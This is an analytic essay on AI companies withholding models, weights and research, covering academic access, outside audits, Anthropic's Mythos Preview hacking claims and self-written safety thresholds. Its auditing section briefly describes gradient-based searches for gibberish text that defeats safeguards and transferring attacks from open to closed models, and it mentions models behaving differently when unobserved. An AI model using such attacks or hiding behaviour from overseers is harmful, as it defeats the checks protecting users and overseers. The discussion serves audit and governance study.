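Universities had fallen behind companies in AI long before these disputes, for reasons that have little to do with safety. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to companies' greater access to computing power, data and skilled staff. In 2021 the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. By 2024, 90% of notable AI models came from industry. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview two years later, so that kind of restraint can't have caused the imbalance.

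Commercial secrecy would also have kept most of these models closed. Anthropic was willing to sell Fable to anyone but did not disclose its size, architecture, training data or training methods. There is no reason to think the company would publish the weights even if every safety concern about Fable disappeared.

The two explanations are connected, though, because withholding a model excludes people only if building another is expensive. The effect also depends on what the company withholds. If it published its training methods in full but kept the weights, the university group in the example would know how to build the model but would still be $99.5 million short, while the rival firm would save a great deal of trial and error. Publishing methods alone could therefore help large companies more than universities. Publishing the weights would spare the group the cost of training, although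 a very large model is also expensive to run.

The fairest comparison for safety restraint is usually with ordinary sale, since releasing the weights was seldom the alternative. Fable, the best model on general sale, costs $50 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output. Ignoring the smaller charge for input, the student with $5,000 could buy 100 million tokens. That isn't full access in Howard's sense, because the student can't examine or alter the weights, but it is enough for a great deal of research. Keeping a model internal removes that access. Restraint has probably had little effect on the gap in who can train frontier models, but it could widen the gap in who can use them much more.

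If computing power is the main problem, publishing more research would only partly help. Chesterman and Loy point to shared public computing, such as the US National AI Research Resource pilot and Britain's Isambard-AI. Even with such resources, they do not expect universities to compete with companies at the frontier, and would prefer that universities focus on judging and verifying research rather than racing to produce it.

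### Whether open models spread the power

Releasing a model can also strengthen a large company. David Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argued this against the common assumption that openness disperses power. Chesterman and Loy cite their 2024 work on models that are open in name only, where a firm releases the code and weights but withholds the training data or the means of evaluation, so it looks transparent while keeping control. Outsiders can run and adapt such a model, but they can't rebuild it and depend on the firm for the next version.

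A firm may also sell something that users of a free model need. Nvidia released its first flagship open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in the week before Fable, and Lambert welcomed the release as a sign of a healthier American open-model movement. Nvidia mainly sells the chips used to train and run models, so it gains when more people train and run them. The models are just as useful to a university, but a field full of open models could still depend on a handful of firms.

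In late 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best models on sale by months rather than years, which weakens the claim that withholding gives a company lasting control. A delay of months is tolerable for many research purposes. It is also hard to reconcile with Howard's loop, in which the leaders pull steadily further ahead, because a strong loop should make the lag grow.

But a comparison with models on sale leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that open models are four months behind the best public model, which is eight months behind what its maker uses internally. Researchers who rely on open models would then be a year behind the company, and they could not measure most of that gap.

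The short lag may also depend on companies continuing to sell their best models. Some developers of open models probably train them on the answers of closed ones, a practice called distillation, which is one reason Anthropic tries to block it. Lambert suspects that Chinese laboratories get particular value from the models' written-out reasoning. If a company stopped selling access to a model, nobody outside could train on its answers, and open models might fall further behind even if their developers had the same money and skill. Knowledge would still spread when staff changed jobs or rivals made the same discovery, but more slowly than when anyone could pay to use the model.

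## Which claims can outsiders no longer check?

Anyone who can pay to use a model can test some of its maker's claims about it, even if the maker keeps the weights private. Claims about what a model can do are usually easier to check than claims that its risk is acceptably low, because one success can prove a capability. Safety claims are mostly about things that should not happen, and an outsider who sees nothing go wrong may not have looked in the right place.

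What the outsider needs also depends on the particular claim:

| Claim | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The model solves 73% of a set of hacking tasks | The model, the test, the settings and some knowledge of the training data |
| Discovery | The model found a flaw in a web browser | The flaw itself |
| Reliability | Most of the flaws the model reports are real | A fair sample of its reports, including the mistakes |
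| Safeguard | A filter stops people from using the model to make weapons | Permission to attack the filter |
| Disposition | The model behaves the same way when nobody is watching | Often the weights, training records or logs from inside the company |

Settings can change a benchmark score considerably. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the British government's AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens per hacking task so that it could compare them over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer estimate how long a task they could manage. Training data can also affect the score, because it may have included the test questions.

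An ordinary customer who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. Access to a version of the model without the filter helps outsiders tell the difference. A safe harbour can also give them permission to attack the safeguards.

Claims about a model's dispositions, or how it tends to behave, are the hardest to check. If only the company's staff use a model, outsiders can't observe its behaviour, and the company's logs may be the only evidence.

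### Testing a model from the outside

Most outside testers can only send a model questions and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets an auditor read the weights, watch the model's internal activity and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as its training data, its source code and the company's own test results.

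Casper and colleagues compared 14 testing techniques. An auditor with black-box access can use four of them, and an auditor with white-box access can use ten. The remaining four need outside-the-box information. As far as the public knew in early 2024, companies had given auditors only black-box access and limited documents in voluntary audits of the leading closed models.

The main weakness of black-box testing is that an auditor can ask only so many questions, so the tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and find that the answers don't differ, but that result covers only the questions the auditor thought to ask. With white-box access, the auditor could train a simple program to guess the user's politics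 from the model's internal activity. If the program failed, the model probably had no basis for treating the two users differently. This is stronger evidence but not proof, since a better program might find information that the first one missed.

White-box access also allows stronger attacks on safeguards. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and use those calculations to search automatically for text that defeats the safeguards. This text often looks like gibberish that nobody would think to type. Researchers have partly got around closed weights by developing attacks on open models and then trying them on closed ones, which produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor who can train the model further can also find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, which matters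 if somebody steals the weights.

Some problems are easier to find in documents and data than in a model's answers. Researchers who examined widely used public training datasets, for example, found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, but also lists its advantages: it works on any model, however the company built it, shows how the system would behave in practice, and carries less risk than deeper access. Black-box access may be enough to check a claim about what customers will experience, but it isn't enough to check a claim that a model has no hidden dangerous abilities.

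Evaluators' access to AI models has improved since 2024, but unevenly. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that some evaluators can now read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This can help them tell whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Some evaluators also get more time, though still typically days rather than weeks. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators also have no way to verify much of the technical information that companies supply.

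The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. The highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, would suit a model with a sudden jump in capabilities, or one whose release depends on the evaluation's results. They acknowledge that an evaluator who sees the word probabilities might work out details of the model's design, and that a leaked list of a safeguard's weak points would help attackers. They think companies can probably manage these risks with precautions that other industries already use.

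### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

By that standard, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was a strong candidate for the deepest level of access. Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims about the model much better than others.

The easiest claims to check concerned flaws that maintainers had already repaired. Carlini and colleagues described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. A third flaw, 17 years old, let anyone on the internet take full control of some servers running the FreeBSD operating system. Any competent programmer can read the old code and confirm that these flaws existed. Carlini and colleagues also said that the model found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw with no human help after the first request. An outsider would need a record of the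 run to confirm that.

They also compared how often Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could write exploits, or working attacks, for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Outsiders could repeat the Opus 4.6 test, since that model was on sale, but only people with access to Mythos Preview could repeat the other.

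The biggest claim was that the model had found thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic was still withholding. As evidence, Carlini and colleagues reported that security contractors hired by Anthropic had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining findings were as good, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

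There was little reason to assume that the unreviewed reports would be as good. Anthropic had human reviewers check the flaws that looked most severe, so the 198 reports weren't a random sample. The 89% also measures agreement about severity, which is weak evidence of how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist.

Anthropic did have a good way to confirm one large class of flaws. Many were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't touch. A standard tool detects these errors, so the model could prove one by triggering it. Carlini and colleagues said this was why they had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg. But the model also reported logic flaws, such as a way to log in without a password, where the program does nothing that a tool would recognise as forbidden. The researchers acknowledged that they could not validate these nearly as well.

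### The missing false-alarm rate

Ten days after the announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on Schneier on Security, that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel". They asked how often the model flagged sound code as vulnerable. Researchers studying similar models had found that those that detect nearly every real bug also tend to report plausible but imaginary bugs in patched code.

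Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, separately made the same objection. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she also points out that Anthropic did not compare the model with existing automated security tools. She thinks that refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation helped Anthropic's safety-first image and made it harder for experts to validate its claims.

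A tool's false-alarm rate can greatly affect what share of its reports are real. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code), and 10 of them contain a real flaw. A tool that detects 90% of real flaws reports 9 of the 10. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 9,990 sound functions, that adds about 100 reports, so only about 8% of its 109 reports are real. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01% instead, the tool would raise about one false alarm, and about 90% of its 10 reports would be real.

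Both versions of the tool find the same nine flaws. If experts rated only those nine for severity, they would agree with both versions equally often, and the company could publish the same impressive figure for either. But if an expert needs a day to check each report, finding one real flaw takes about 12 days of work with the first version and just over one with the second. An attacker would have to do the same checking. The missing rate of false reports therefore affected how dangerous the model was as well as how useful, and Anthropic withheld the model because of that danger.

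Anthropic gave a partial answer on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on its programme for using the model defensively. The report states that the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found 1,587 (90.6%) to be real. This is the share of assessed reports that were real, not the false-alarm rate per function, but it puts Mythos Preview much closer to the second version of the invented tool than to the first.

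The model's severity ratings did less well. The reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 flaws, or 62.4%, as high or critical. They gave about 31% of the real flaws a lower rating than the model had. In April the contractors had disagreed with the model's exact rating in only 11% of cases. The 31% and 11% figures measure slightly different things, but the April sample seems to have made the ratings look more reliable than they were.

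Anthropic did not explain how it chose the 1,752 flaws, and it gave no comparable figure for the 16,817 that the model rated medium or low. The figures also do not show how many real flaws the model missed.

Schneier was still suspicious in June, when Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data "fishy" because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. It also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said that most reports were still within the usual 90 days for repair, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that others were overwhelmed and had asked it to slow down. These explanations are plausible, and the low number of patches doesn't by itself suggest that the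 flaws were imaginary. But outsiders couldn't yet examine most of the flaws to check whether they were real.

### What outsiders established

The AI Security Institute could test Claude Mythos Preview itself, so it didn't have to rely on Anthropic's figures. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

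The institute noted that the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and repeated the tests. This version completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10. By then the model was solving the longest tasks in the institute's separate set of hacking puzzles nearly every time, so the institute could no longer use those puzzles to measure how much better it was than other models.

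The change of version also explains part of the public disagreement about the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group, found that some tests used an early internal version and others used the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. People who said that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often right about the early version. A name like "Mythos Preview" can cover several models, so anyone checking a claim needs to know which one the company tested.

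Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. It concluded that the advance in writing exploits was real.

Some of the most useful benchmark results still depended on Anthropic to run the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two new academic benchmarks that were hard enough to separate Mythos Preview from other models. In ExploitBench, models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine behind the Chrome browser, and a program scores the results. Mythos Preview took full control of the engine in 21 cases, and no other model did so under the same conditions. Anthropic ran all the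 Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, who verified them. Anthropic also ran its own models on the other benchmark, ExploitGym.

The ExploitBench arrangement is much better than a company checking its own results. ExploitBench's creators could check that each exploit did what Anthropic said, although they had to trust the company to hand over every run. The results also agree with the AI Security Institute's own tests, which makes selective reporting less likely.

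The evidence about finding flaws was weaker. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so companies were also searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. AISLE, a security startup, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is usually easier than finding it in a large codebase, so this doesn't prove that the small models would have found them.

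Results with individual programs were mixed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and its team judged the model's false-positive rate to be lower than human testers'. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the AI tools the project had already used.

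The curl result may depend as much on curl as on the model. When a program has few flaws left, false alarms make up a larger share of the reports, even if the tool is just as accurate. In the invented case, if the program had one real flaw instead of ten, only about half of the better version's reports would be real. The curl maintainers noted that there weren't many false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. The May figures support the claim about false alarms better than the claim about judgement.

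By June, there was good outside evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning known flaws into working attacks. It was still unclear whether it was also much better at finding flaws on the same budget. Outsiders had not established how it would perform against well-defended networks or on specialised software, such as the programs inside medical devices. Schneier and Lie expected the model to do worse on such software by itself, but worried that an attacker who knew the field could compensate for its weaknesses.

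### Secrecy for other reasons

For reasons unrelated to misuse, companies have also reported results that outsiders could not check. In January 2020, a team at Google Health reported that its AI system could outperform radiologists at breast cancer screening. The study received wide press coverage, according to *Scientists voice concerns, call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*, an article from UHN, the Canadian hospital network where some of the study's later critics worked. That October, Nature published an objection from a large group of scientists, *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020). It accepted that AI had high potential for screening but argued that the missing methods and code undermined the study's scientific value.

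Google's McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) replied to their critics that releasing medical data widely changes the balance of risks and benefits for the patients it describes, and that hospitals rarely publish large sets of scans linked to cancer outcomes. This is a good reason to protect the scans, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the code. With the code and a full description of the method, another hospital could have trained a similar system on its own patients' scans and compared the results.

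As in the later disputes, a real danger justified withholding one thing but did not settle whether the team should have withheld the rest. The danger here was a loss of privacy, which people could recognize without believing that the screening system could be used as a weapon.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, is a more systematic measure of what companies leave out. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. Of these, 34 concern what went into the company's main model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven companies prepared reports on their own practices. The researchers gathered the information for the other six, including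 Anthropic, and gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

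The drop from 2024 overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, says the researchers added new items and made several others harder to satisfy. They also scored some companies for the first time, including the two at the bottom. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the most transparent companies in 2025, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

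Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI scored zero on 28 of the first 29 items, nearly all of which concern data and computing. It scored only for disclosing its web crawler's name and how website owners can block it. OpenAI did not disclose the size of its training data, though a rounded number would have earned the point. It also left out the amount of water used in training, which would be of little help to anyone planning an attack.

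The index doesn't record why a company withheld something, so it can't show how much of the secrecy was about safety. Publishing model weights didn't guarantee a high score, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all did so and averaged only 30.

Companies disclosed more about their test results, but many gave too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests, and only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Even if outsiders can repeat a test on a commercially available model and get the same score, they may not know how much of that score came from memorized answers.

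## Who decides what is dangerous, and can a safety reason be told from a commercial one?

The company that makes a model usually also decides how dangerous it is. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it had no written rule to apply. Frontier companies have since written their own safety frameworks. These list the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, set a threshold for each, and describe the precautions the company will take when a model crosses it. Some laws now require the largest developers to publish such a framework, but the companies still set the thresholds.

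### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It sets thresholds for four dangers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, where AI could help either people with basic technical training or well-funded teams trying to develop new weapons. The other two are AI systems that could sabotage important work and AI that automates research.

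Anthropic's experts test the models and draft a risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

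Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that hacking is not one of the four dangers. Anthropic therefore held back Mythos Preview without having published a threshold for that decision.

Anthropic also revises the thresholds it has. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes since February under five headings. Two cover thresholds, one for automated research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. The other three cover the dates a report applies to, redactions, and governance and review.

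The threshold for automated research had three wordings in five months. In February it referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant capabilities improving twice as fast, which is harder to reach because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In July it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

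Suppose good ideas became harder to find and progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI tools restored it. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress without triggering the threshold. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace might just continue. That argument is sensible, but both revisions ruled out a reading under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner.

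The policy once had a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic recorded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a complete rewrite of the policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic writes there that adding an earlier one "may be sensible". Losing a threshold that was becoming hard to apply may make little practical difference, because the sabotage threshold covers some of the same worry.

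The wording also affects outsiders' access. The policy requires an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a risk report both covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to properly assess its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and such a decision can be disputed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which saw a private version of the report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

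The May change to the weapons threshold was narrower. The threshold now covers models that can substitute for scarce human experts, of whom Anthropic suggests there are perhaps hundreds in the world. Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about leaving out other ways a model could help.

Under its July policy, Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public report and try to give a brief reason, as it had already done in February. But it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must see it, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made this change because the company had grown and some material is sensitive. This weakens a check that the policy relies on, because Anthropic expects employees who have read the full report to object if the public version misleads people.

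Other revisions gave the trust more power. Since April it has been able to request an external review, and it must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust did not request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

A company that assesses its own risks can still report that they have increased. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August document raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The document also disclosed the eleven-month lapse described in the article's title. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but concluded that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from the research organisation GovAI, is more reserved. It welcomes the reports' transparency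 but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

### How OpenAI's framework compares

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divided responsibility in a similar way. A group of staff advised on safety, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. But the two companies tracked different dangers. OpenAI's list included hacking, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement, so a model like Mythos Preview could have crossed a threshold at OpenAI but none at Anthropic.

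OpenAI and Anthropic also set different thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's highest level included a model that could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. But OpenAI also had a lower level, for a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

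OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk. The 2025 version dropped it from the tracked categories and left it to other policies, such as the rules for users. OpenAI had earlier withheld GPT-2 because of a danger close to mass persuasion. The company may well have been right both times, but it didn't need outside approval for either decision.

Both companies also let their rivals' behaviour affect their own precautions. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's February rewrite separated what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argued that if only careful developers stop, the careless ones set the pace. GovAI thought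 admitting these limits was better than keeping promises the company would not follow, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Mowshowitz expects companies to take their thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects a company to rewrite or work around a threshold when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects the company to treat an obviously risky model that falls just short as if it had crossed. He thinks companies should sometimes be allowed to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would avoid writing strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a release is already waiting on it.

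In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring that the security standard for its more dangerous models protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the main threat was many people getting past the model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. Anthropic may be right, but an outsider could not tell whether it had reconsidered the threat or had run out of time to meet the old standard.

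The choice of standard can decide a result even when the research is honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta. When the company's researchers measured benefits to users' well-being, they counted a result if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election used a stricter standard that corrected for the number of outcomes tested. In those studies, people who stopped using the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, and the corrected probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 7.6%. That was too high to count as an effect on the election, but low enough to have counted as a benefit to well-being. The correction is good practice, but the company's research held evidence of harm to a higher standard than evidence of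 benefit.

Anthropic writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties, rather than the companies themselves, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. It is less clear what standard those third parties would apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and worries that talk of auditing companies' safety claims has got ahead of the science. An outside judge would therefore have to develop standards as well as apply them, which is difficult if the evidence stays inside the companies.

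### Competition and safety in the same sentence

Frontier companies rarely hide that they have commercial reasons for secrecy. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for leaving out the model's size and architecture, hardware, computing power, training method and dataset construction. OpenAI said it planned to share further details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness, but it did not name them or set a date in the report.

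Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more direct in interviews. He told Fortune (2023) that the company was withholding information primarily because of competition. In an interview with The Verge, part of which appears on downes.ca, he called competition and safety both "self evident" reasons, but said safety was not yet as important as competition and would become more important. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years, because it made no sense to give away something that would eventually be extremely powerful.

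Sutskever's answers suggest that safety may have been a sincere reason for withholding the details, but that OpenAI would presumably have withheld them anyway to protect its lead. The report also gives the same two reasons for withholding very different kinds of information. A description of the training method might help somebody build a dangerous model, but it is harder to see how a rough figure for the computing power would, particularly when anyone with enough money to use the figure could make a good guess.

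Google DeepMind's restrictions looked even more commercial. Seven current and former research scientists told the Financial Times, for its April 2025 article *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race*, that the company had introduced tougher internal vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One said they could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

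One employee said DeepMind had also stopped research that showed Google's Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than its rivals. The same person said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws, and said it routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Most of these accounts were anonymous, and the two sides may partly have been describing different papers.

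Publication restraint is supposed to prevent safety problems, but if the employee was right about Gemini, the company withheld evidence of one. Either way, outsiders would have seen no paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call suppressing inconvenient internal research perhaps the least detectable way for an industry to influence science. Company researchers generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. When Facebook employees reported that banning certain accounts had reduced hate speech, for instance, readers could not find out whether the company had already tried other remedies that failed.

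Anthropic similarly gave safety and commercial reasons together for its redactions. In a 2025 pilot risk report, it said it had removed some passages either because they would directly increase the risk of misuse or because they were commercially sensitive. It gave almost the same explanation for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Readers could not tell from these general statements which reason applied to a particular redaction. The July policy allows redactions for legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. If the company gives the specific reason for each redaction, readers will know what it claims, but only someone who has seen the passage can say whether the claim is true.

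A company's decision to withhold a whole model is no easier to explain. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model, which it called Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It said it did not plan to release the model. Mowshowitz could think of several good reasons for this. The model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up Anthropic's rivals. The last reason could be about safety or business, depending on whether the worry is that a rival would be reckless or that it would compete successfully.

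### The charge that danger claims serve incumbents

In late October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that favour the companies it regulates. He said campaigns about the dangers of AI would end with a few companies controlling it. The same week, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were creating fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open models.

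They had some reason to be suspicious. In May that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Licensing tends to favour large companies because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose a licence cost $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would hardly notice it, but a startup with revenue of $5 million would have to close. A rule against publishing weights would be worse for open-model developers, since it would forbid their main product.

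Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and that governments needed to start work on regulation before much more capable systems arrived. Altman had also told the senators that he did not want licensing to burden small companies. Anthropic likewise asks regulators in its current policy to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. These assurances come from interested parties, but critics can check them against the text of a proposed law.

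Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, gave a better reply when he pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Many academics with no model to sell shared his concern, so the belief can't simply be a product of company lobbying. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a commercial interest, because it had released the weights of Llama 2 that July and would have lost from restrictions on open models. If commercial interest discredited an argument, it would discredit the arguments on both sides.

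Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe tobacco, asbestos and oil companies that hid evidence of harm for decades. An AI company that advertises the danger of its product seems to do the reverse, but it may also benefit commercially, because when it warns that a model is too powerful to share, it also tells investors that the model is powerful. A finding that the model misleads customers has no such appeal. A company could therefore exaggerate the dangers that make its model look impressive and hide the embarrassing ones. Anthropic's disclosure about its missing bioweapon filters counts against that suspicion in its case, because the news was purely embarrassing.

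LeCun and Ng worried mainly about restrictions on other developers. Their charge applies less well to a company that holds back its own product and loses the sales. It fits Anthropic's limits on using Claude Fable 5 for AI development better than it fits the decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

### How much withholding proves

Most outsiders know only that a company has withheld something, and they can conclude little from that. Suppose a company makes 1,000 findings, 200 of which would be hazardous to publish. An outsider who knows nothing else about a finding should estimate a 20% chance that it is hazardous.

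Suppose a company has 1,000 findings, of which 200 are hazardous and 800 are harmless. It withholds 180 of the hazardous ones (90%) and 480 of the harmless ones (60%), the latter because its rivals could use them. It is therefore 1.5 times as likely to withhold a hazardous finding as a harmless one. Of the 660 findings it withholds, 180 are hazardous, so learning that it withheld a finding raises the probability that the finding is hazardous only from 20% to 27%.

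Now suppose the company sometimes also does something expensive, such as giving up a product based on the finding. It does this for 90 of the hazardous findings (45%) and 40 of the harmless ones (5%), so it is nine times as likely to do it when the hazard is real.

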